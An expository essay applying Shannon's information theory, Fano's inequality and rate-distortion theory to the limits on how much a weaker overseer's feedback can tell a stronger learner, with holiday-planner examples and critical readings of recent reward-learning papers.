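# Information-theoretic limits on what a weaker overseer can convey to a stronger learner

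## What the overseer sends and how it is counted

An overseer directs the work of a learner that knows more, computes more or works faster, and has to tell the learner what it wants. The learner can discover this only from what it already knows and what the overseer sends. People who train AI systems are overseers when they grade a language model that writes faster than they can read. So are a client instructing a lawyer and a patient telling a surgeon which risks are worth taking.

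The target is what the overseer has to convey, which may be a goal, a reward function (a rule that gives every outcome a score) or a rule for labelling cases, such as deciding which e-mails count as fraud. Feedback is everything the overseer sends, including labels, comparisons between two options, demonstrations, answers to questions and verdicts on finished work. A stronger learner can still learn from a weaker overseer's feedback. For example, a surgeon may know far more medicine than the patient and still not know whether this patient would give up a year of life to keep the use of a hand.

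### Three ways to be weaker

An overseer can know less than the learner. For example, a traveller who asks an automated planner to arrange a holiday may know what makes a good holiday but not that the ferries stop in October, and so may approve a plan that strands them on an island. Thinking harder would not help, because they cannot work out the ferry schedule from what they already know.

An overseer can also have less computing power than the learner. It may hold all the relevant facts and be unable to work out what follows from them, as when a chess beginner sees every piece on the board but misses a mate in six. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) formalises one version of this limit. Its agents are controllers with a fixed number of memory states, acting in an environment they only partly observe. Histories that no controller of a given size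 can tell apart are grouped into one class. In one example, an agent with sixteen memory states separates 781 classes of history, while an agent with a single state separates 289. The paper is mainly about a large agent sending messages to a small one, such as an AI informing a human, and it proves that under stated conditions the small agent cannot recover the large one's intent below a certain message rate. Feedback goes the other way, from the small agent to the large one, and an overseer that cannot tell two histories apart cannot reward one and penalise the other.

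Finally, an overseer can be short of time or bandwidth. Zheng and Meister surveyed typing, movement, perception and memory and found that people perform such tasks at roughly 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can remove each second. For typing, it is calculated from the number of characters typed per second and how unpredictable the text is. Other researchers contest the figure, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares it with a higher one for speech, about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. The speech rate varies little between languages because faster ones carry fewer bits per syllable. The exact number matters little here. At 10 bits per second, an eight-hour day yields 288,000 bits, the size of a 36-kilobyte text file, and at the rate of speech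 it yields about four times that.

Most oversight runs far slower than either. A reviewer who reads an answer for ten minutes and then presses one of two buttons has sent at most one bit in 600 seconds. Reading and weighing the answer is the bottleneck in that case. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) builds on this idea by modelling human feedback as two steps, from values to judgements and then from judgements to visible signals, where the first step is typically the bottleneck.

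### Measuring information

The method of counting comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages and set aside its meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The amount of information depends on how many messages the sender could have chosen and how likely each one was.

An outcome with probability p conveys log₂(1/p) bits of information when it occurs. An outcome with probability one half therefore conveys one bit, as does the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In computing, "bit" also means a binary digit, a stored 0 or 1. A binary digit carries at most one bit of information on average, and less if the receiver can predict it better than chance.

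Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything that might happen. For a target T that takes the value t with probability p(t),

H(T) = Σ p(t) log₂(1/p(t)).

The probabilities here are the learner's prior, which is how likely it considers each possible target before any feedback. Entropy is zero when the learner is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when n targets are equally likely. An uneven prior gives a lower entropy. In Shannon's example, four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits if they were equally likely.

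Mutual information measures how far one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Write F for the feedback and H(T|F) for the average uncertainty about the target that remains once the learner has seen it. Then

I(T;F) = H(T) − H(T|F).

The result is never negative. It is zero exactly when target and feedback are statistically independent.

Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two sets of probabilities over the same possibilities:

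D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log₂(P(t)/Q(t)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes drawn from P using a code designed for Q. If Q is the learner's prior and P is its belief after particular feedback, the divergence measures how far that feedback moved the learner. Its average over all possible feedback is the mutual information between the feedback and the target. The order of P and Q matters. If Q gives a target zero probability and P does not, the divergence is infinite, which matches the fact that no evidence can lead a learner that follows the rules of probability to a target its prior has ruled out.

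A channel, last, is anything that turns what one party sends, X, into what another receives, Y, with fixed probabilities p(y|x). Its capacity is the largest mutual information that one use can carry, over all the ways of choosing what to send:

C = max I(X;Y), the maximum running over the probabilities p(x).

In Shannon's example, a source sends 1,000 equally likely binary digits per second over a line that flips one in a hundred. The line conveys 919 bits per second, not the 990 left after subtracting the ten errors, because the receiver does not know which ten digits are wrong. If the line flipped half the digits, the receiver would still get about 500 right each second but learn nothing, because random guessing would do as well. Shannon proved that suitable coding can bring the error rate as close to zero as desired at any rate below the line's capacity, and that no coding can do so above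 it.

The channel includes the overseer's own mistakes, since a grader who presses the wrong button has the same effect as a noisy line. Shannon showed that messages can be sent reliably at rates close to capacity, but his result relies on a sender who encodes them redundantly over long blocks of signals. A person who judges answers one at a time does not do this, so capacity is an upper bound on what they can convey, and they may fall far short of it.

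### Ten answers and 1,024 goals

Suppose the traveller's wishes come down to ten either-or preferences: coast or mountains, hotel or tent, and so on. If the planner has no idea about any of them, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely goals, with an entropy of ten bits. Ten truthful yes-or-no answers, one per preference, identify the goal. Nine cannot always do it, since nine answers can come out in only 512 ways and some goals must then share a pattern. (Fano's inequality turns a shortfall of this kind into a minimum rate of error.)

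Suppose the traveller instead tells the planner whether the home side won each of ten evenly matched football games. The planner again learns ten bits, but they are about football, so all 1,024 holidays remain as likely as before. Only information about the target, measured by I(T;F), helps the planner book the right trip, and it can be less than the number of bits sent.

Relevant feedback can convey less than one bit per answer. If the planner asks, "Is it exactly goal number 17?", a yes would identify the goal, but the chance of a yes is only 1 in 1,024, so the answer conveys about 0.011 bits on average. A question that splits the remaining goals in half yields a full bit.

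The number of bits an answer can carry does not depend on how hard the question is. "Coast or mountains?" takes a second to answer, while "Which of these two forty-page itineraries would suit you better, allowing for delays, weather and your companions' moods?" might take a week of study. If the planner thinks either answer equally likely, each reply conveys at most one bit. The hard question may be the one that matters, but a weak overseer may be unable to answer it. An overseer who guesses sends a binary digit that carries no information about the right answer, as in Shannon's coin toss. Debate, in which two capable parties argue opposite answers before a limited judge, is an attempt to help such a judge correctly answer harder questions, but the verdict is still a single yes or no.

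The remaining quantity is the information the learner supplies itself. If the planner has read the traveller's old letters and narrowed the field to eight goals, it needs only three answers instead of ten, because the letters supplied the other seven bits. In general, the number of answers a good code needs depends on the learner's prior. Weaver gives an extreme case in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*: a choice between two messages is one unit of information whatever the messages are, even if one is the whole text of the King James Bible and the other is the word "Yes". A single binary signal can select the Bible for a receiver who already has a copy.

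Shannon gives the digits of π as a more extreme case. A machine that computes them produces a fixed sequence with no element of chance, so its entropy is zero and no channel is necessary, because a second machine at the far end can compute the same digits. Shannon added that this may be impractical. In principle, the overseer doesn't need to send anything the learner can compute for itself, though the computation may take the learner a great deal of work. The learner can't work out the traveller's taste for tents by computation alone.

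### Bits about human values

In the post *the big picture of alignment talk part 1*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the central challenge of getting AI systems to do what people want as getting enough bits about human values to narrow a search space down to solutions compatible with them. A commenter objected that such bits are everywhere, since almost anything a camera records and almost any page of the internet contains information about human values. The commenter also held that information is only an upper bound, because someone with an excellent line to a person who speaks another language still has a translation problem that more capacity will not solve. Wentworth answered that a bit is the ability to cut a search space in half, and then said that getting enough bits is less of a problem than getting bits that are actually about human values.

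Part of this dispute can be resolved by specifying whose probabilities go into the calculation. Suppose the traveller answers by nodding, and the planner thinks a nod is equally likely to mean yes or no where the traveller comes from. The first nod then conveys nothing about the goal, so the mutual information already reflects the translation problem, as Wentworth's usage requires. If the traveller answers all ten questions this way, under one fixed convention, two goals remain possible, the true one and the one that differs from it on every point. The planner has then received nine of the ten bits but is still as likely as not to book everything the traveller dislikes. The commenter is therefore right that a large amount of information guarantees very little about the outcome.

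Two difficulties remain however the information is counted. The first is that mutual information requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each. The traveller's goals came as a list of 1,024, but nobody has such a list for human values. The second is the commenter's deeper worry that people do not know how to give an AI any particular values, in which case identifying the right ones would do little to solve the problem. Bounds on information concern whether the learner can know the target and do not address whether it will pursue it.

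### Limits of information and limits of computation

After six of the ten answers, sixteen goals remain, and the traveller would have given the same six answers for any of them. A planner a million times faster would still guess the right goal only one time in sixteen. If it finds other evidence, such as the old letters, it will do better, but that evidence is a second source of information and has to be counted too. Given the prior and the feedback, a bound on information holds however clever the learner is, because processing the feedback cannot add to the information it contains about the target.

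Bounds that depend on the learner's limited computing power are less secure than bounds on information. The traveller could number the goals from 0 to 1,023, hide the right number at an agreed place among the digits of a very large prime, multiply that prime by an even larger one and send only the product. Multiplying is easy, so a weak overseer can do this. The product has just one pair of prime factors, so it contains all ten bits about the goal, and a learner with unlimited computing power can recover them. A learner that cannot factor the product gets no practical use from them. A faster machine or a better algorithm would change that, and nobody has proved that no fast factoring algorithm exists. More computing power can overcome this kind of limit, but the planner with six answers would still need a seventh.

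## Upper limits from counting and from lossy judgement

Suppose the traveller has twenty either-or preferences instead of ten, so that the planner faces 2²⁰ equally likely goals, a little over a million. After n yes-or-no answers, the planner has seen one of at most 2ⁿ patterns, and it can book only one holiday for each pattern. It can therefore book correctly for at most 2ⁿ of the goals, so its chance of success is at most 2ⁿ/2²⁰. With fifteen answers, that is 1 in 32. The limit still holds if the planner chooses each question based on earlier answers, because the questions then form a tree that splits in two at each answer and has at most 2ⁿ endpoints.

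This count treats every answer as a full bit of information. A distracted traveller who answers forty yes-or-no questions can produce 2⁴⁰ patterns of answers, far more than there are goals, so counting sets no limit even if the answers are close to random. A limit for such answers has to be based on how much information they carry about the goal.

### Fano's inequality

The first step from information to error is the data-processing inequality. As before, T is the target and F the feedback, with T̂ the learner's guess. If the learner knows nothing about the target except through the feedback, then

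I(T;T̂) ≤ I(T;F).

The feedback F and the guess T̂ together provide I(T;F) of information about the target T, because the learner made its guess from the feedback alone and the guess adds nothing. This total also equals I(T;T̂) plus whatever the feedback adds to the guess, which cannot be negative, so I(T;T̂) ≤ I(T;F). By the same reasoning, a longer chain can convey no more information than its narrowest link.

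The second step is Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain roughly as follows. Someone who sees the guess and wants to find out the target can first ask whether the guess is right. If it is wrong with probability P, the reply carries h(P) = P log₂(1/P) + (1−P) log₂(1/(1−P)) bits. When the guess is wrong, M − 1 candidates remain, and picking out the right one takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. So

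H(T|T̂) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(M − 1).

Since h(P) is never more than one bit, rounding it up to one and M − 1 up to M gives a simpler form for M equally likely targets:

P ≥ 1 − (I(T;F) + 1) / log₂ M.

Fifteen one-bit answers carry at most 15 bits, so with 2²⁰ targets the planner's error is at least 1 − 16/20 = 0.2. With nineteen answers, the bound is zero.

| Yes-or-no answers | Least error, by counting | Least error, by Fano's inequality |
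|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 0.969 | 0.20 |
| 19 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Counting gives much the stronger limit here. Fano's inequality is weaker because mutual information is an average. Fifteen bits could also arrive as a three-in-four chance of learning all twenty preferences and a one-in-four chance of learning nothing, and a planner in that position fails only a quarter of the time. The inequality has to cover that case too, although fifteen binary answers cannot produce it. (Rounding accounts for a little of the gap: the unrounded form still gives an error of about 0.04 at nineteen answers.)

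Fano's inequality is more useful for the distracted traveller. Suppose each answer carries a quarter of a bit about the goal, and a mistake on one question does not affect the next. Scarlett and Cevher show that such answers together carry at most the sum of what each carries alone. Forty answers then carry at most ten bits, so by Fano's inequality the probability of error is at least 0.45, whereas counting gave no limit.

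### Targets that need only be met roughly

Scarlett and Cevher also give a version of the inequality for approximate success, which replaces log₂ M with log₂(M/N), where N is the largest number of targets that a single guess can satisfy. If the traveller will accept a holiday that misses up to two of the twenty preferences, each holiday suits 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 goals, and the 20 bits fall to about 12.3. The lower bound on error after ten answers is then about 0.10 instead of 0.45, and after twelve answers the bound rules nothing out.

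Rate-distortion theory gives a limit in terms of average error. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest mutual information between target and guess that allows an average error of D. By the data processing inequality, the feedback must carry at least that much information about the target. If each preference is between two equally likely options and D is the fraction the learner gets wrong, the formula in Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith (2015), *Indirect Rate-Distortion Function of a Binary i.i.d Source*, gives R(D) = 1 − h(D) bits per preference, where h is the binary entropy function.

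A client with 1,000 such preferences who will accept 100 errors must therefore send at least 531 bits. The obvious method takes 800 bits: the client answers 800 questions and the planner guesses the other 200, getting about half of them right. Codes that come close to 531 bits exist for long lists, but they require both sides to hold a catalogue of roughly 2⁵³¹ complete lists of preferences. The client finds a list that differs from their own in about 100 places and sends its number. People who answer questions one at a time don't do anything like this. The calculation also treats all errors alike, although some, such as an error about a peanut allergy, are more serious than others.

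### One judgement per target

*The Alignment Bottleneck* applies Fano's inequality to a two-step model of feedback, in which values U shape an inner judgement H, which in turn shapes the expressed feedback Y. Both steps take place within a context S that both sides can see, such as the answer under review. The cognitive capacity is the most information about the values that the judgement can hold, and the articulation capacity is the most information about the judgement that the feedback can carry. The total capacity C is the smaller of the two in each context, averaged over contexts. The data processing inequality then gives I(U;Y|S) ≤ C.

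The lower bound needs a list of M equally likely targets, each with an action that suits it and none of the others. In the simplest case the suitable action costs nothing and any other costs at least Δ. With C in bits, the average loss is then at least

Δ (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M).

If M is 2²⁰, Δ is 1 and the capacity is 9 bits, the loss is at least 0.5. Reducing the loss to 0.1 would require a capacity of at least 17 bits.

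The paper pairs this floor with a ceiling from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a learner may do on new cases than on its training data. The learner starts with probabilities Q over its possible parameter settings and ends, after m pieces of data, with probabilities P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss on new cases ≤ loss on training data + √[(D(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m],

where D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in natural units, or nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A learner that moves a long way from its starting point to fit a few examples thus gets a weak guarantee. What is new in *The Alignment Bottleneck* is a link between this divergence and the capacity of the overseer. Averaged over datasets, D(P‖Q) is at most mC + m I(U;S), plus one term for what the learner picks up about the quirks of its particular data and another for a poorly chosen Q. Floor and ceiling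 apply to the same loss if the training data come from the same list of M targets and the training loss is the expected true loss given the feedback.

The ceiling is much less informative than the floor. The mC in the numerator grows as fast as the 2m in the denominator, so if the divergence is as large as the capacity allows, the bound on the gap never falls below √(C/2), however much data the learner has. Once C reaches 2 nats (about 2.9 bits), √(C/2) reaches 1, the largest possible loss. A larger capacity also raises this ceiling while lowering the floor.

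The paper's most striking conclusion is that more labels alone cannot get the learner below the floor, since the floor does not depend on m, the number of training examples. This is correct within the paper's set-up, but only because each training example concerns a new target and the learner chooses its action from one piece of feedback about the current target. For example, a planner who has served a thousand clients, each of whom nodded once, may have learned very well what nods mean, but it still has only one nod from which to work out what the next client wants.

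In much real feedback, though, all the judgements bear on a single target, as when a company collects a hundred thousand comparisons to teach a model one set of standards. The relevant quantity is then I(U;Y₁,…,Yₙ|S), the information in all n judgements together, and the proof does not limit it to C.

### Fresh looks and repeated reports

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a Fano bound for one fixed reward function and n comparisons. The bound uses a sum with one term per comparison instead of a single capacity, and each term limits how well that comparison can distinguish two candidate reward functions. If each comparison carries at most half a bit and there are 2²⁰ candidates, the lower bound on the probability of choosing the wrong one is 0.925 after one comparison and reaches zero after 38. At that point the bound no longer rules out reliable identification, but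 whether information accumulates across comparisons depends on where the loss occurs.

Take a traveller who has to say which of two holidays would suit them better and is right 70% of the time. If they think about it afresh each week, and each week's mistakes are independent of the last, the planner can go with the majority. After 11 verdicts the majority is wrong 7.8% of the time, and after 21 only 2.6%. If instead the traveller makes up their mind once and repeats the verdict every week, the error stays at 30%. All the reports then pass through the same inner judgement H, so by data processing

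I(T;Y₁,…,Yₙ) ≤ I(T;H),

which is about 0.12 bits here, however large n becomes.

A formula in Atalik, Köse and Gastpar (2022), *The Price of Distributed*, covers both cases. In what information theorists call the CEO problem, a chief executive wants to know a quantity X but hears about it only from M agents, each of whom has observed X with an independent error. If X has variance σ_X², the errors have variance σ_W² and everything follows a normal distribution, the smallest possible mean squared error is

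σ_X² σ_W² / (M σ_X² + σ_W²),

even if the agents can send unlimited bits. With both variances equal to 1, this is 1/(M + 1). One agent leaves an error of 1/2 however long the report, while ten leave 1/11 and a hundred leave 1/101.

Information lost before anything is sent also makes each later bit less useful. Suppose the client with 1,000 preferences is mistaken about 5% of them. Under the formula Kipnis and colleagues give for this case, no amount of feedback brings the planner below 5% errors. Reaching 10% takes 0.69 bits per preference, compared with 0.53 if the client made no mistakes.

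Information can be lost without anyone making a mistake. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a patient whose pain lies between 0 and 1 but who reports it on a ten-point scale. Every level of pain within a band of width 0.1 produces the same number, which leaves a variance of 0.1²/12, or 1/1,200. Collecting more reports doesn't reduce it, because the same pain always gets the same number. A less consistent patient could tell the doctor more. If their answers wavered between 6 and 7 in a known way, the share of sevens would show how close the pain was to the boundary. Mguni and colleagues suggest adding richer evidence, such as photographs of an inflammation.

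Even fresh judgements may not remove all error if the target moves, because older judgements go out of date as fast as new ones arrive. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2026) shows that when the sender observes a drifting quantity with noise, some error remains at any message rate. For instance, if a client's wishes drift at random and a day's drift is typically as large as the error in one judgement, daily judgements leave a long-run mean squared error of about 0.62 times that of a single judgement.

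Xing identifies a further loss, caused by inattention, that occurs even when the target is fixed and the judgements are independent. In Xing's model, the log-odds that an evaluator prefers one answer to another are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that the evaluator would find after full reflection, β is how much attention they pay to it, and η is the effect of a habit such as favouring whichever answer comes first. When attention is low, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows as 1/(β²Δ²), so halving β quadruples the number needed, and at β = 0 no number is enough.

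More labels can make up for low attention if the learner knows how low it is. If it does not know β or η, it can recover only the sum η + βΔ, even from unlimited labels. An even split between two answers may mean they are equally good, or that one contains a serious error nobody noticed. The learned ranking can be wrong even when, for every pair, most evaluators are right. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, and evaluators pay ten times as much attention when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C. The Bradley–Terry method, the usual way of turning comparisons into scores, then places B above A, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

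Evidence other than the choices themselves, such as response time, can help here. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about the signed gap between the bars but only 0.0001 bits about its size. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, since people took an average of 2.2 seconds over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest gaps. Annotation platforms typically record response times already, but these figures may not carry over to judging essays, which is much harder than judging angles.

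### Error floors in human supervision

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) claims more broadly that a learner that depends mainly on human supervision keeps some excess error however much data and computing power it has. The main theorem assumes that all information about the right answers reaches the learner through the human signal, and that training, in the limit, fits that signal as well as possible. It also assumes that every rule that fits the human signal best does worse on the true task than the best available rule, by at least some amount γ greater than zero.

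The theorem concludes that the learner's excess error stays at or above γ. That is hardly surprising, because the learner ends up with a rule that fits the human signal best, and the third assumption already puts every such rule at least γ below the best. Whether human supervision has this defect is the question that matters, and the theorem does not address it. Random mistakes alone need not produce it. If people mislabel 20% of e-mails at random when marking fraud, the rule that agrees with their labels most often is still the true one, so γ is zero. (This is one way in which students can beat their teachers.)

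Rodriguez Dominguez also derives floors in six mathematical frameworks, which vary in quality. The rate-distortion version limits the learner's accuracy on each answer by the information in a human signal about that answer. Applied to single e-mails, half of them fraudulent, it would set a floor of 20% errors, yet many noisy labels together can reveal a simple rule exactly. *The Alignment Bottleneck* likewise counts one label per target. Another version states that a bias in the human reward always reduces true value if it varies between the learner's options. This is false as stated, because a bias in favour of the option that was already best changes nothing. The causal version is sounder. If two different right answers lead people to give the same signals with the same probabilities, no quantity of those signals can distinguish them, as with two levels of pain that people rate with the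 same number.

The experiments are small. In the first, Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small language models on 1,000 pairs of AI answers labelled with human preferences and tested them on 300 more, with three runs each. The experiment compared them with a mixture that also used the probability another language model assigned to each answer.

| Model | Accuracy with human labels only | Accuracy with the best mixture |
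|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.399 | 0.458 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.441 | 0.465 |

Rodriguez Dominguez reads the improvement as support for the theory, but every accuracy in the table is below the 0.5 expected from chance. Reversing every choice of the models trained on human labels alone would give accuracies of 0.559 to 0.601, better than any of the mixtures. When a model does worse than chance, adding almost any unrelated signal will move it towards 0.5, so the improvement is weak evidence for the theory. The experiment also could not reveal a gap between human judgement and the truth, because the test answers are themselves human preferences. The results don't level off as a floor would suggest, either. The accuracy of RoBERTa-base trained on human labels alone rose from 0.349 with 2,000 training pairs to 0.457 with 16,000, and with 8,000 pairs all three models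 did better on human labels alone than on the mixture.

A second experiment used artificial data with a known reward. Accuracy was again at chance level, between 0.493 and 0.513 for every mixture of the human and auxiliary signals, although the distance between the learned and true rewards grew with the weight on the human signal. The clearest gains came on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy at picking the correct solution rose from 0.696 with the human signal alone to 1.000 with the auxiliary signal alone. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it rose from 0.481 to 1.000. In both cases, a perfect result was inevitable because the auxiliary signal was whether the solution was correct, which is also what the test scored.

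The principle that these last experiments illustrate is sound all the same. If A is evidence other than the overseer's feedback F, then

I(T;F,A) = I(T;F) + I(T;A|F).

The data processing inequality limited the learner because feedback was its only source of information about the target. Evidence from another source adds the second term, and if it settles everything the feedback left open, no floor remains. That evidence must not have passed through the same judgement, so asking the traveller to repeat last week's opinion adds nothing, and neither does consulting a model trained only on the traveller's answers. A ferry timetable helps if the traveller was mistaken about ferries, just as running a program shows whether it works when its reviewer cannot tell. No such test exists for a preference for tents, but the planner might learn a little from how long the traveller hesitated over the brochure.

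## What the learner already knows and how many bits remain

A planner that has arranged the traveller's holidays for years needs less feedback than a new one. Suppose it can tell from its records that, on each of the twenty preferences, the traveller takes their usual option 95% of the time, whatever they choose on the others. Any of the 2²⁰ goals could still be the right one, but they are no longer equally likely, so the traveller can send fewer bits on average by using shorter codes for the likely ones.

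A code gives each target a string of binary digits. No string may be the beginning of another, or the planner could not tell where a message ends. A string of L digits therefore uses up a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the available space, and these fractions can add up to at most 1. If each target with probability p gets log₂(1/p) digits, its string uses up exactly the fraction p, and the fractions add up to 1 because the probabilities do. (Rounding lengths up to whole numbers adds less than one digit per message.) The traveller can then shorten one string only by lengthening others, and no code of this kind has an average length below the entropy.

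A holiday that is usual in every respect has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so a traveller can specify it to a planner with good records in 1.5 bits. Each departure from habit adds 4.2 bits, so a holiday with one departure takes 5.7 bits and one with two takes about 10. On average, a holiday also takes 5.7 bits, compared with 20 for a planner with no records, because the planner's knowledge supplies the other 14.3. A traveller who wanted the opposite of everything usual would need 86 bits, over four times as many as if the planner had known nothing.

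### When the two sides have different priors

Suppose the code suits a prior Q, so that target t has a name of log₂(1/Q(t)) bits, but the targets really come up with probabilities P. The average length is then

Σ P(t) log₂(1/Q(t)) = Σ P(t) log₂(1/P(t)) + Σ P(t) log₂(P(t)/Q(t)) = H(P) + D(P‖Q).

The average number of extra bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q. If the traveller retires and now breaks each old habit half the time, the old code takes 44 bits on average where 20 would do. If the traveller still rarely breaks a habit but the code assumes even odds for each one, the code takes 20 bits where an average of 5.7 would do. The overconfident code therefore wastes 24 bits on average, and the vague one about 14. Overconfidence can waste far more than this, since the divergence has no upper limit.

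In these examples both sides use the same code, so the planner always understands the messages, although they are too long. Misunderstandings start when each side relies on its own prior. *Compression without a common prior* (Juba, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) describes a speaker who says the number n to mean the nth most likely thought. This is close to the shortest possible code if speaker and listener rank the possibilities identically. If the planner's ranking differs even slightly from the traveller's, "number three" may produce the wrong booking, and nothing in the message reveals the mistake.

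Their remedy assumes that the sender's prior p and the receiver's prior q never differ by more than a factor α on any meaning. The two sides also share a dictionary that lists a random string of every length for each meaning, so a short string has many meanings and a long one has few. The receiver picks whichever listed meaning is most likely under q. To convey a meaning m, the sender uses the shortest of its strings for which every other listed meaning m′ is less likely than m by a factor of more than α². Then

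q(m) ≥ p(m)/α > α p(m′) ≥ q(m′),

so the receiver also finds m the most likely. Fewer than α²/p(m) meanings are likely enough to cause confusion, and a string of about log₂(α²/p(m)) digits usually separates m from all of them. The average length is at most H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits.

If the priors can differ by a factor of α = 1,000, not knowing the other side's prior therefore adds up to 22 bits to the message. Braverman and Juba (2018) proved in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* that no error-free scheme can do much better in the worst case. Accepting a failure rate of ε reduces the extra length to log₂ α + log₂(1/ε) + 1 bits, which is 17.6 bits for a failure rate of 1%.

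When the receiver cannot reply, the sender can need more extra bits than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is at most log₂ α, or 10 bits. Braverman and Juba explain that the sender does not know q and cannot learn anything about it, so one message has to be clear to every receiver whose prior lies within the factor α. If the receiver can tell the sender when to stop, the number of extra bits is essentially the divergence. A planner that can signal that it has understood may therefore save the traveller about half of the extra bits.

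Avoiding all ambiguity can take many bits. Juba and colleagues proved that if no string ever has two meanings, some meaning out of M needs at least log₂ M − 1 bits, even when both sides are already certain of it. With 2²⁰ possible holidays, the traveller could need 19 bits to tell the planner something it already knew. Ordinary instructions are short because the listener rules out the silly readings.

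The scheme's bit count makes it look better suited to a weak overseer than it is. The overseer needs a bound on how far the learner's expectations differ from its own, which is hard to set when the learner has read far more than the overseer. The overseer also has to check each string for likely misreadings before sending it, and Juba and colleagues did not consider how much computation this takes.

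### Sending a sample instead of a name

Sometimes the overseer has no single target. A traveller who would enjoy any of several hundred restaurants only needs the planner to choose among them with suitable probabilities. Harsha, Jain and colleagues studied a general version of this task in *The Communication Complexity of Correlation*. Alice sees a value x and sends a message to Bob, who must produce a y drawn from a distribution that depends on x. Alice and Bob share a random string. The paper proves that the message must average at least I(X;Y) bits, and that I(X;Y) plus a term on the order of its logarithm is enough. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) uses the simpler bound of 2I(X;Y) + 6 bits, which becomes 2I(X;Y|Z) + 6 if Alice and Bob both also know Z.

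In one method, the overseer and learner share a random list of candidates, drawn with the probabilities the learner would use without guidance. The overseer sends the position of a candidate it accepts. According to *Rejection-Sampled Linear Codes for Lossy Compression and Channel Simulation* (2025), sending this position takes about as many bits as the divergence of the overseer's target probabilities from the learner's, plus a logarithmic term.

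Sending few bits can still require a lot of work. Suppose one menu in 2²⁰ would please the traveller, who likes all the suitable ones equally. The position of the first suitable menu takes about 21.4 bits to send, but the traveller reads a million menus on average before reaching it. Any scheme that works through such a list in order needs this kind of search, because its running time grows at least exponentially with the logarithm of the largest ratio between wanted and default probabilities.

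### What training supplies

Language models offer a way to compare the bits overseers send with the bits learners need. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Developers then adjust it with much less feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a reward makes successful behaviour more likely.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates how many bits such rewards convey in policy-gradient methods, the usual kind for language models. After each attempt, these methods change the model in a direction that would make the attempt more likely, multiplied by a number for how much better than average it scored. The model's own output determines the direction, so only the number depends on the reward function. By the data-processing inequality, an attempt that a checker marks right or wrong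 therefore conveys at most about one bit of information about the reward function.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At no more than one bit per attempt, that gives at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, which gives at most about 5.3 million bits. The actual amounts can be much lower. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from its attempts, and one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets 0.08 bits per attempt. The one-bit limit may not hold for other training methods. A learner that also learned to predict its surroundings could absorb more from each attempt, though the extra bits would describe the surroundings and not the goal.

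A program marked the answers in both cases. If people instead supplied the bits by comparing one pair of answers per minute, 320,000 bits would take at least 5,333 hours, or 2.7 working years of 2,000 hours, and the larger figure would take about 44 years. The quick choices between tilted bars that Xing reanalysed yielded information faster, at roughly 0.2 bits per second. The table also includes the typing and speech rates from the first section.

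| Way of answering | Bits per second | Hours for 320,000 bits | Hours for 5.3 million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison a minute | 0.017 | 5,333 | 88,700 |
| Quick choices between tilted bars | 0.2 | 440 | 7,400 |
| Typing and similar tasks | 10 | 8.9 | 148 |
| Speech | 39 | 2.3 | 38 |

Typing conveys information 600 times faster than making one comparison a minute, though much of what people type or say may be irrelevant to the goal. An overseer who explains a verdict in a sentence or two could convey far more than the verdict alone, provided the learner can use the explanation.

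### How small a change is enough

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how little a model has to change. They added 13 numbers to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and used reinforcement learning to adjust only those. Each of the 13 scales a fixed random pattern of changes across the model. At 16 bits each, they take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

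The adjusted model scored 91% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. It is unclear how much of this was improvement, because the paper gives the model's original score as 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table. The gains on harder tests are clearer. With 196 adjustable numbers, the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 53.2%, close to the 55.2% reached by adjusting every parameter. (The first and last of these averages come from another team's work, so small differences in testing may play a part.)

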